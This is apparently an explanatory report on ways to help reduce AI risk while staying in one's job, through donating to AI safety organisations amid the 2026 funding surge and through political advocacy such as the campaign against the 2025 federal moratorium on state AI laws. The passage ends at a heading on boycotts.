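# Helping reduce AI risk without changing careers: donating, advocacy and skill-building

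## What people who stay in their jobs are advised to do, and why a career change is the usual first choice

People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can help in two broad ways. They can take a full-time job that aims to reduce the risk, or keep their current job and donate, campaign, spread accurate information or prepare to change careers later. AI risk here means large-scale dangers. People might lose control of AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. A company, a government or a small group might use AI to gain power that nobody else can check. Malicious users might use AI to help make a biological weapon, for example. Much of the concern is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

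Much of the advice on how to choose comes from 80,000 Hours, a British non-profit named after the number of hours in an average career. Co-founder William MacAskill dates its founding to October 2011. It runs a website, a podcast, a job board and a one-on-one advice service, and now operates independently of its former parent, Effective Ventures (80,000 Hours, 2025). Its ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how people can do the most good. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it covered many other causes. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), its staff said they would put their proactive effort into AGI and do little or no research on careers in unrelated fields, which they called a bet that might fail. They have since moved their AGI forecast slightly later.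 Since January 2026, they have considered AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though they give neither period a probability above half.

80,000 Hours shares a funder with many of the employers it recommends. By January 2026 it had received about £45 million in donations, including more than £20 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, according to 80,000 Hours' *Our donors*. Most of the money Coefficient has given away came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Coefficient is also the largest funder of AI safety work, with $400 million in 2025 compared with $60 million from Longview Philanthropy, by the figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels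 a Bit Uneasy*, reproduces a *New York Times* report that Moskovitz was among the earliest investors in Anthropic, a leading AI company, and that he worries about AI advancing too quickly for society to control. Readers therefore have some reason to check 80,000 Hours' career advice against other people's. But the case for actual bias looks weak, because 80,000 Hours put AI at the top of its list in 2016 and the earliest Coefficient gift in its donor record dates from 2017.

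### The order of the advice

Benjamin Todd, another of the founders, advises people with a few years' work experience in 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do*. They should first spend 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and meeting people in the field, and then apply for jobs. If those applications fail, they should ask people in the field how best to use the next 3 to 12 months. Todd turns only then to people who can't change jobs, advising them to donate, promote clear thinking about the issue, mobilise others, or get ready to switch when an opening comes. People at the start of their careers should also try a round of applications, but most will need to build skills for one to three years first.

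80,000 Hours' *Get our guide to what makes for a high-impact career* argues that a 1% increase in a career's impact would justify up to 800 hours of planning, because 800 hours is 1% of an 80,000-hour career. By the same reasoning, 200 hours of planning are justified if they increase the impact of a whole career by 0.25%, or of its second half by 0.5%.

Todd kept to this order in an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in May 2026. Qureshi (2026), who conducted it, condensed the suggestions for people who stay put into a top three:

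- Donate to organisations working on the problem.
- Spread ideas, because in Todd's view everyone talks about AI but very few people have taken in what is happening. Even correcting misconceptions on social media counts.
- Build political will for a pause of a year or two if AI systems begin to speed up their own development, since Todd doubts that companies would stop unprompted.

He thought the second of these was perhaps even more neglected than giving. He said that a career change, for anyone who can manage it, "will have an even bigger impact", but he did not estimate how much bigger.

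Other advisers have drawn up similar lists. The AI Futures Project is the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one of the two endings is human extinction by 2030. Its guide, *What you can do about AI 2027*, lists three main "non-professional activities", starting with public discussion on blogs, social media and podcasts, followed by private conversations with friends and family, and then donations. The suggestions are for people who already work on AI safety as well as those who don't. The guide gives politics less weight than Todd does, describing organised advocacy as something that "may also play an important role".

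Older advice differs mainly on donations. A few years ago, a well-informed adviser could still write that there were few obvious places to donate, and suggest investing the money until better opportunities appeared. The rest of the older advice is still sound. It recommended talking to people, looking at job postings, saving enough to afford a career switch, and accepting a seat on the board of an AI company or similar body if offered one.

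None of these lists includes ordinary volunteering, which is many people's first idea. 80,000 Hours' *3 evidence-based ways anyone can have a real impact*, a general guide for people in any job and with any cause, warns that untrained volunteers can easily take up more of a manager's time than their work is worth. It instead recommends giving 10% of one's income, political advocacy, and acting as a "multiplier", which means helping other people do more. For example, someone who passes a job advert to a better-suited friend who then gets the job has done at least as much good as if they had taken it themselves.

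### Terms that the comparison depends on

Counterfactual impact is the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it. 80,000 Hours' *Which careers help the most people?* illustrates this with smallpox eradication. Donald Henderson ran the World Health Organization's eradication programme and often gets the credit, but the programme existed before he joined and would probably have succeeded under someone else. Viktor Zhdanov lobbied the organisation into starting it, and without him eradication would have come much later, if at all.

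For donors, the same idea applies to the marginal donation, which is judged by what it adds to the money an organisation would have had anyway. In July 2026 Coefficient announced a $1 billion gift to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, and both organisations then lowered their funding thresholds, as *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* recounts. A small donor's next $1,000 would therefore tend to pay for something less cost-effective than it would have in June. Funging is a related problem, in which one donor's gift causes another to give less. If a foundation had planned to cover a charity's whole $100,000 shortfall and a private donor sends $10,000, the foundation may send only $90,000. The charity is then no better off, and the private donor has in effect given $10,000 to whatever the foundation funds next.

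Personal fit is how well someone would do in a particular role. Fred Mulder thought about becoming a social worker but realised he would be terrible at it. He became a dealer in Picasso prints instead and has given away roughly £10 million.

An organisation is funding-constrained if it is held back mainly by a lack of money, and talent-constrained if it is held back mainly by a lack of suitable people. A charity with three good applicants but money for only one salary, for example, is funding-constrained. The distinction is not always clear in practice. Todd's example in the interview was METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, which told him it had about 30 promising projects but only enough staff for one or two in the next quarter. Todd counts METR as a place where money helps, even though it seems short of talent, because the people it needs could earn huge salaries building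 AI systems.

### The case for changing jobs

One long-standing argument is that people are far better at their jobs than at anything else they do. An accountant has had years of practice and feedback at accounting, and probably very little at lobbying or reading machine-learning papers. If accounting is what the accountant does best, they can help most by doing it for an organization that works on AI risk, or by donating part of their salary.

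A career change also gives people far more time to work on AI risk. A full-time job provides about 2,000 hours a year, roughly 13 times the 150 hours that come from working three hours a week alongside another job. At three hours a week, Todd's preparatory reading alone takes between seven weeks and well over a year.

Counting hours alone understates the value of full-time work in some ways and overstates it in others. Full-time staff get better at the work, meet the people who make decisions, and build career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and savings that put them in a better position to help later. But somebody else would often have taken the job. If the runner-up would have done it 90% as well, the person hired adds only a tenth of the 2,000 hours, or 200, which is not much more than the 150 spare-time hours (assuming nobody else would have put those in). At 92.5%,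 the two are equal. This estimate is crude, because the runner-up may go on to do other useful work, which would raise the figure, and nobody knows how far apart first and second candidates usually are. The case for a career change is much stronger where an organisation can't fill the post at all, because then the full 2,000 hours count.

Todd also argues that an extra person matters more because so few people work on the risks. In the primer he estimates that a few thousand do so full time, so a newcomer could be "one of under 10,000", compared with millions in fields such as international development and climate change. One more person adds 0.01% to a workforce of 10,000, but only 0.0001% to a workforce of a million. That is a large advantage if the most valuable tasks in the small field are still undone. The estimate seems to date from about 2025, and growth in funding since then has probably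 raised the true number. The openings are not only for engineers. 80,000 Hours lists management, policy, communications and community building, and Todd said in the interview that many organisations they surveyed name operations staff among their worst shortages.

### Reasons to stay

Even when announcing their turn towards AGI, 80,000 Hours staff wrote that they still don't think everyone who wants to maximise their career's impact should work on AI. The most general reason is personal fit. Todd guesses that a person can achieve at least ten times more in a path that really suits them. If he is roughly right, someone badly suited to the available jobs would lose most of the 13-to-1 advantage in hours by taking one. He also thinks it is better to excel at something else for two years than to be mediocre at something directly relevant for four.

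Family and money can matter just as much, and someone with a good salary can help by donating part of it. 80,000 Hours describes Jeff, a research technician who retrained as a software engineer to donate more, a strategy known as earning to give. A Google engineer in 2012 earned about $250,000, against $65,000 for the head of a non-profit. By giving away half, the engineer could keep almost twice the non-profit salary and pay for nearly two such heads. That would fund nearly 4,000 hours of work a year, about double what one person could contribute directly. The example overstates the case for giving if applied to AI safety today, where technical staff cost far more than $65,000 and few donors earn $250,000. 80,000 Hours treats earning to give as a baseline that most of its readers could beat in another role, but recommends it to people who suit a high-earning career and lack a good fit elsewhere,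 or who have a family to support.

Some people are already well placed to help from their current jobs. Todd suggested in the interview that someone who has spent ten years rising to an influential position in government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. He was discussing when in their careers graduates should aim to have an impact, but his point is also relevant to such an official, who would give up much of that influence by leaving for a junior post at an AI non-profit.

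Todd also concedes that it is "extremely hard" to know whether one's work makes things better or worse, and adds that anyone who feels confident probably hasn't thought carefully enough. People in the field disagree even about whether to work at the leading AI companies. Some would avoid them absolutely, while others want cautious people inside even the most reckless ones. The same doubt applies to donations and campaigning, so it isn't in itself a reason to prefer spare-time work. But a donor who has second thoughts can give next year's money elsewhere, which is much easier than undoing a career change.

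### The complaint about discouragement

Advice that puts a competitive job first will disappoint many of the people who follow it. Some years before the turn to AI, a member of the effective altruism community complained that many friends came away from the 80,000 Hours website feeling demoralised, alienated and hopeless. The member also argued that most readers would end up on their backup plan, because the recommended careers are so hard to enter, yet the site had almost no concrete advice about backup plans. Another critic added that local effective altruism groups sent newcomers to the site before any screening for who was likely to suit its top careers.

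80,000 Hours replied that it deeply regretted this reaction, but that it also heard from people who had become more motivated and ambitious after reading the site. It disputed the claim that a "huge fraction" of readers came away demoralised, citing a lack of evidence. It wrote for the smaller number of people who might fill the scarcest roles, rather than for a broad public, because its staff was limited and it thought this would do more good. For others, it suggested donating, which it said was a way for most people to have a large impact.

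Neither side had more than anecdotes about how common the discouragement was. The reply openly acknowledges the trade-off and concedes much of the practical complaint, and the shift in focus to AGI has narrowed the range of new advice further. People who stay in their jobs do now get explicit suggestions, but these still come after the career advice. When Qureshi asked Todd in May 2026 what he would tell listeners who don't expect to take an AI-focused job, he first said that his new book offers general methods for choosing a career, whatever cause a reader cares about. He then described the wide range of AI-related problems and jobs. Donating, spreading ideas and politics came up later, after the three-month plan for getting hired.

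## Donating to AI safety organisations after the 2026 surge in funding

Todd argued in the 80,000 Hours interview that money would ease METR's backlog of projects, even though the backlog looks like a shortage of people, because it would pay for computing power as well as competitive salaries. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, is a little more cautious, calling team growth the central constraint and saying that fundraising limits recruitment "to some degree". METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) credits both generous donors and strong interest from candidates for a series of hires, including researchers from top PhD programmes and an experienced chief operating officer. So money can help METR hire, at least sometimes.

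METR may not need a small donor's money. It received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of donors who fund large projects together, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Todd himself didn't think it was the best place to give "by a long route". A gift of $1,000 makes a difference there only if larger funders would not have provided the money anyway. In 2024 there were good reasons to think that larger funders often left such gaps.

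### The case for small donors in 2024

A member of Coefficient's AI policy team, writing in a personal capacity, set out those reasons in December 2024 in *A case for donating to AI risk reduction*. The author disputed the common belief that small gifts merely funge with those of major donors, and described four kinds of work where they don't:

- Some organisations do better work, or have more influence, if no single funder dominates their income.
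- Some events, individual projects and career moves come up too quickly for a large funder to find and assess them.
- The law caps the size of some gifts, such as those to political campaigns.
- Large funders have decided against some sub-areas altogether.

An adviser on one large grant round made a similar case at about the same time. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, then supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, and had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks. The adviser guessed that organisations in these areas had access to only about a quarter of the available money and had to meet a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as other organisations. One reader replied that the argument had persuaded them to sell an extra $200,000 of OpenAI shares so that they could donate sooner.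 But the adviser also expected other donors to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years.

That is roughly what happened to at least one organisation, although the money came from Coefficient. The December 2024 author suggested Epoch AI, which publishes data on trends in AI, for a quick, tax-deductible gift. Small donations would then have paid for extra short reports. Epoch AI's *Support us* now lists $8.5 million from Coefficient in April 2025 and another $22.7 million in October 2026. Coefficient's grantmakers have recommended $68 million over three years, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. A $1,000 gift based on the 2024 advice probably did some good, but the same gift today would add very little.

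### How much money has arrived

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Coefficient alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million to technical safety, security and bringing new people into the field, about as much as it committed to the same work in all of 2025.

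Other funders are growing too. The figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice, where one funder gives through another. Coefficient's share falls from about 72% to 56%, mainly because Longview expects to direct $350 million and the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, about $250 million.

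Far more money could come from Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that those pledges were worth $112 billion at the initial share price. Anthropic's own filing describes them as voluntary, revocable and not legally binding. The founders have not decided who will receive the money or when, and they may have to hold most of their shares until late 2027.

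Employees' gifts are likely to arrive sooner. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a donation-matching scheme. The company adds three shares for every share that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for every share that newer employees pledge. Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion, which would bring in another $53 billion from the company. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Even then, the money may go first into donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money to a charity.

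Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, and expected funding has disappeared before. In 2022 a fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX suddenly made far more money available for AI safety, and some people left their jobs to start new organisations. FTX collapsed within the year. Anthropic is a much sounder business, but a charity that expands now, relying on a pledge that can be withdrawn, takes a similar kind of risk.

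### Whether grantmakers are scarcer than dollars

Many funders now believe they lack people to judge projects more than they lack money. One Coefficient grantmaker estimated that between 30 and 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Coefficient's technical safety team tripled over about a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to $140 million in 2025, with no obvious fall in what each dollar achieved. If good projects had been scarce, the larger team should have had to fund worse ones.

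In a recruitment post quoted by 80,000 Hours, Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, wrote that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in their first year. Without that person, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

Founders are scarce as well. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a public call for people to start AI safety organisations, with talent scouts and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. According to 80,000 Hours, first grants range from $200,000 to $2 million and require no preliminary results. Its staff say the hard part is finding people to take the money.

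When Coefficient advertised for grantmakers in May 2026, one reader said he could name five organisations, including METR, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. He asked why they hadn't received it if Coefficient had unspent money. Coefficient gave several possible reasons. An organisation might want money from other sources, or its extra projects might fall below Coefficient's bar. It might also have found new uses for money since its last grant, or be waiting in a queue that staff had no time to clear.

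The reply is a good guide for small donors. A gift adds most where the organisation needs money from other sources. It adds less where the organisation is still waiting to be assessed, because a large grant may arrive later and make the gift redundant. It adds least where Coefficient has assessed the extra work and decided it wasn't worth funding, unless the donor has reason to disagree. Small gifts can therefore still be useful during a shortage of grantmakers, but the shortage makes choosing well more important than it used to be.

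### Where a small gift can still help

Small and early projects are the most obvious gap left by large funders. Coefficient's 226 listed grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million, while Manifund, a platform where anyone can fund public proposals, made 234 grants averaging about $26,000. A grantmaker who could move $30 million a year can't spend many days on a request for $20,000. But competition to fund these projects is growing. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, plans about $4 million of fast grants in 2026, and another group has announced a $1 million round for projects that need $5,000 to $50,000.

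Speed matters for similar reasons. 80,000 Hours describes two researchers who were leaving a major AI company, had other job offers, and would probably not have started their organisation if Coefficient had been slower to fund them. A donor who knows such people can decide in a day. But if nobody else has funded a project, other funders may have turned it down for good reasons that a small donor never hears about, a problem known as adverse selection.

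Perhaps the most durable reason to give is to help organisations stay independent, which a large funder can't do by spending more. According to its website, METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept gifts from employees of the leading ones, so it can't draw on most of the Anthropic windfall. METR's *Why donate?* says independent funding helps keep its research accurate. Some people in the field also worry that donors with Anthropic shares will favour technical research over campaigns to restrain the industry. That is plausible, but most of those donors haven't given anything yet.

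Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that the gifts it recommends to outside donors can be 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety spending, meaning the last and least valuable grants Good Ventures makes. The figure is widely repeated as a broader comparison between outside donors' gifts and Coefficient's own. Coefficient offers this advice to people who give at least $250,000 a year. It explains the figure by citing much the same gaps as the 2024 advice, plus the general shortage of money, but gives no calculation.

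Part of that explanation also applies to ordinary donors. Some organisations want only a minority of their income to come from Good Ventures. If a think tank sets the limit at half, every $10,000 it raises elsewhere lets it accept another $10,000 from Good Ventures. This is funging in reverse, and it can double the value of a gift if Good Ventures wants to give more.

The estimate also dates from October 2025, before Coefficient's spending rose sharply. Good Ventures' marginal grant has probably become less valuable since then, which would raise the ratio, but Good Ventures may also have filled some of the funding gaps that outside donors were relying on. This evidence doesn't justify multiplying the value of a $500 gift by 2, let alone 5.

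### Lobbying groups and candidates

In 2026 one donor adviser urged people to give to political advocacy instead of AI safety research. The argument was based on US tax law. Donations to a 501(c)(3) charity are tax-deductible, but the charity can do only limited lobbying. A 501(c)(4) group can lobby freely, but donations to it aren't deductible. Most private foundations, donor-advised funds and company matching schemes can't easily support 501(c)(4) groups, so these groups need individual donors. Eleven large technology companies spent over $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which the adviser called the biggest 501(c)(4) in AI safety, spent $310,000.

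That ratio of more than 300 to 1 exaggerates the imbalance, because the companies' total includes lobbying on subjects other than AI and the smaller figure is for one group. Canelakes reports that Anthropic has since given $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. The gap is still large, and individual donors can fill it more freely than most institutions can.

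One reader objected that the real divide is between research and advocacy, since some 501(c)(3) groups, such as PauseAI US, also campaign and are short of money. Another pointed out that the adviser had missed several of Coefficient's large policy grants by searching its database for the word "policy". The adviser accepted both points. Outsiders also struggle to tell which lobbyists are good, and ControlAI, one of the recommended groups, was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more.

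At a 30% tax rate, a fully deductible $1,000 gift to a charity costs the donor $700, the same as a non-deductible $700 gift to a 501(c)(4) lobbying group, so the lobbying group has to do about 1.4 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. Since 2026, US donors who itemise their deductions can claim a federal deduction only for donations above 0.5% of their income. Someone who earns $100,000 and gives $10,000 can therefore deduct $9,500, which at a 30% rate saves $2,850 and leaves a cost of $7,150.

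Donors can also give directly to political candidates. Another adviser has estimated that the best political donations do about five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4) groups, but the reasoning is mostly private. Only US citizens and permanent residents can give, the donations are public, and the law caps them. The cap helps small donors in one respect, because a billionaire can't cover a candidate's whole budget with direct gifts.

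Outside money can also backfire. In 2022 a group funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate in Oregon who campaigned on pandemic prevention. Flynn lost the Democratic primary, and some donors think the backing hurt him.

### Choosing how to give

A donor with little time can give to a fund and leave the choice to its grantmakers. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000. The *AI safety funder bulletin* warns of possible delays while the fund reorganises. Donors can also use Manifund to back a regrantor, who receives a budget and decides alone how to spend it. This suits donors who trust a particular person's judgement more than a committee's.

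In a donor lottery, people pool their money and one of them, drawn at random, decides where it all goes. If 20 people put in $5,000 each, everyone has a 5% chance of directing $100,000. On average each person still directs $5,000, but only the winner has to do the research, and a week of research is much easier to justify for $100,000 than for $5,000.

Giving directly makes most sense for donors who know something funds don't, or who want to support lobbying that funds can't. They should be wary of giving to friends, whose work is hard to judge fairly.

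In August 2026, a forecasting company used an AI system to assess 18 open funding proposals. For each proposal, the system estimated the chance that someone outside the project would act on its work by the end of 2028 (for example, by citing it in an official document) if a donor gave nothing, part of the amount requested or all of it. The forecast for no donation allows for other donors stepping in, so the difference between that forecast and the others estimates the donation's counterfactual impact, which a direct donor would want to know.

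| Proposal | Full request | Chance with no gift | Chance with full request | Points gained per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 20 |
| Abram Demski's research | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 7.6 |
| ControlAI | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 3.1 |
| Transluce | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | 0.5 |
| Timaeus | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 0.5 |

The company ranked the proposals by total gain, which put ControlAI first. The last column divides that gain by the amount requested, which puts AI Safety Camp well ahead of ControlAI. Neither ranking shows which gift is best, because the outcomes differ. ControlAI's was 250 parliamentarians signing its statements, and AI Safety Camp's was established safety groups adopting two pieces of its participants' work. The company also sells the forecasting tool and didn't contact the applicants. The useful part is asking what would happen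 without the gift, and donors can put that question to any organisation themselves.

### A donation compared with a hire

Someone who earns $100,000 and donates 10% gives $10,000 a year. Forethought, a research non-profit that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a 2026 budget of either $4.1 million for about 13 staff or $5.1 million for about 16 (*2025 Fundraiser*, 2025). Both work out to roughly $320,000 per employee, including overheads. The donation would therefore pay for about 3% of one employee's time, or 62 hours of a 2,000-hour year.

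If the runner-up would have done the job 90% as well, a person who took it would add 200 hours of work a year, and a donor would have to give $32,000 a year to match that. If the runner-up would have been 97% as good, the $10,000 donation would do about as much as taking the job. The new employee may also have to stop donating, which would subtract 62 hours from what they add. But if the post would otherwise have stayed empty, the new employee would add the full 2,000 hours, and matching that would take $320,000, more than three times the donor's salary.

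The gap is widest for people who could become grantmakers. If a new grantmaker gives out $30 million that would otherwise have waited a year, and the delay would have reduced its value by even 10%, the grantmaker adds the equivalent of $3 million, or 300 donations of $10,000. Few people can get these jobs, though, and Coefficient often hires fewer people in a round than it wanted.

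## Political advocacy and public communication in spare time

Few people can become grantmakers or give away $10,000 a year, but almost anyone can phone a legislator. A call takes about five minutes and costs almost nothing. It is hard to tell whether a call changes anything, because legislators hear from many people at once and have many reasons for voting as they do. The best-documented example in AI policy is the July 2025 defeat of a plan to stop US states from regulating AI.

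### How the moratorium on state AI laws failed

In 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing almost any state or local AI law to the budget bill that President Trump called the "One Big Beautiful Bill". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, had suggested the idea in 2024. Supporters said that companies couldn't cope with 50 different sets of rules and that China would benefit from the confusion. The moratorium worried people concerned about AI risk because Congress had passed very little AI law, so the states were the most likely source of binding safety rules.

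Opposition only picked up after the bill had passed the House, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, admitted she hadn't known it contained the moratorium. In the Senate, budget bills can't include provisions that have little to do with the budget, so Ted Cruz, chair of the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal grants. States that regulated AI would lose access to a $500 million fund. Opponents warned that the wording also put a $42 billion broadband programme at risk, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025).

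Campaigners mostly asked ordinary people to sign petitions and contact their senators. Americans for Responsible Innovation and two other groups collected over 25,000 petition signatures in two weeks, according to MacKenzie's *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*. Demand Progress (2025), which led a coalition of more than 140 groups, says its campaigns prompted over 100,000 people to warn Congress about "reckless AI policies", which may include more than the moratorium. The moratorium's opponents also included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

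The moratorium still came close to passing. On the weekend before the vote, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, its most outspoken Republican critic, agreed with Cruz to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws. Nguyen describes the next 24 hours in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, persuaded the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon on the morning of Monday 30 June to give an hour of his show to the subject. They and their guests kept urging viewers to call their senators. Davis later said that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts. Bannon also phoned Blackburn to promise his audience's support, while Davis pressed Trump's team to keep the president out of the argument.

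By that evening Blackburn had abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether. Trump made no statement. At about four in the morning the Senate voted 99 to 1 for the amendment, with even Cruz in favour and only Thom Tillis against. The House accepted the Senate's version, and the bill became law without the moratorium.

### How much credit the callers deserve

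The 99-1 vote makes the result look more certain than it was. Before Monday evening, only two Republicans, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, seemed sure to side with the 47 Democrats. Blackburn then changed her mind, which brought the count to 50-50, but an amendment fails on a tie. Susan Collins provided the 51st vote. Most of the other Republicans seem to have given up once they were losing and Trump had offered them no political cover, so their votes are poor evidence that callers persuaded them.

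Blackburn's reasons for backing out are disputed. Bannon implied that his support gave her the confidence to do it, but her spokesperson denied that he had persuaded her. She had opposed the moratorium from early on, and groups were telling her that a loophole in the compromise would remove Tennessee's protections for children and artists. But Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, said that events went much as Bannon and Davis described. His account carries some weight because his institute also opposed the moratorium and could have claimed more of the credit.

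If Davis's figure is right, the 9,000 contacts averaged 90 per senator. At five minutes each, they would have taken 750 hours, less than half a year of full-time work. Even a small contribution to the result would have justified that much time. But the callers also depended on Davis, who realised the deal could still be broken and knew whom to phone. Someone who called a week earlier, or called a senator whose vote was never in doubt, probably made much less difference.

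The campaign was also only loosely related to the risks that concern this report's advisers. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* quotes a commentator who was glad of the result but thought the winning opposition had "essentially nothing to do" with his main worries. Senators heard about child safety, artists' rights, states' rights and distrust of large technology companies. People worried about losing control of AI could join that coalition, and AI safety groups did, but its success doesn't show that senators would respond the same way to warnings about extinction.

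### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

The vote protected state laws for a while but didn't settle who should regulate AI. Less than three months later, California passed SB-53, which requires the largest AI companies to publish safety protocols and report catastrophic incidents, and New York followed with a similar law. By November 2025, Republicans in Congress were trying again to override state laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

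Pressure of this kind can work without a new federal law. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it and before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

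Proposals in Congress have moved towards preserving stricter state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also have overridden some, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). But in November Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the House bill, proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws remain in force. By 4 December Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI, none of which would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

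None of these bills has passed. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, report that in October some Democrats feared Republicans would push through their own bill before Democrats take control of the House in January. Constituents who care about AI regulation still have something specific to ask for, which wasn't always true of AI policy.

### How a constituent's message is meant to work

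Legislators seldom read messages or answer calls themselves. Staff usually check that the person lives in the state or district, record the subject and their position, and pass totals or a few striking examples to the legislator. Legislators can see from the totals what voters care about, and a sudden rise suggests that some voters may remember the vote. Staff can easily recognise form letters, so a short personal message that names a bill and asks for a particular vote is generally more useful.

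Contact can also make staff pay attention to a subject they would otherwise ignore. The former head of one advocacy group estimated that an average congressional staffer has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If that is roughly right, a few dozen calls to an office could noticeably affect whether anyone there reads about a bill.

Political scientists have tested parts of this process by randomly choosing which legislators to contact. In *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), Daniel Bergan found that an e-mail campaign for smoke-free workplaces substantially affected how New Hampshire state legislators voted. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Bergan and Richard Cole found that phone calls from constituents made Michigan legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support an anti-bullying bill.

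That is a large effect for so little work, but the estimate has a wide margin of error because Michigan has only 148 state legislators. In a later paper, *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer report null effects from all four of their field experiments on lobbying in two state legislatures. Together, the studies suggest that contact sometimes changes votes, but that advocates shouldn't count on a 12-point effect.

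The Michigan result probably doesn't carry over directly to the U.S. Senate. If it did, applying it to all 53 Republican senators in 2025 would have shifted about six votes, when the amendment needed four. A member of the New Hampshire House represents about 3,500 people and a U.S. senator from Tennessee about seven million, so one message is much more noticeable in New Hampshire. Senators also face heavier pressure from party leaders and industry. But many legislators are still forming their views on AI, which helps advocates. The experiments are therefore a better guide to state AI bills, or to an obscure vote in Congress, than to a national fight in which every senator has already taken a side.

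### What volunteers can do now

PauseAI, a grassroots movement that wants an international pause in the development of the most powerful AI, offers the longest list of options. PauseAI's *Take action* suggests e-mailing politicians, joining or organising protests, handing out flyers, signing petitions, starting a local group, and asking one's employer to take a position on AI risk. It also provides lobbying tips and a tool for writing e-mails, which it calls "completely overpowered". The New Hampshire study offers some support for sending e-mails, but not enough to justify that description.

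ControlAI campaigns for limits on superintelligent AI. Its website helps people find and write to their legislators, while its staff brief lawmakers and ask them to sign a public statement. By December 2025, more than 100 UK parliamentarians had backed its campaign. The forecasters who assessed its funding request in August 2026 defined success as 250 signatures. A signature is a weaker commitment than a vote, but constituents can reasonably ask for a signature when there is no bill to vote on.

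Besides sending messages, people with a few hours a week can volunteer for a grassroots group or an election campaign, as 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* suggests. The work includes phoning voters, knocking on doors and helping with operations. 80,000 Hours also warns about the burden of managing untrained volunteers, but this applies less to phone banks and door-knocking, because campaigns can teach those jobs quickly and need many people to do them.

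### Boycotts and correcting misconceptions

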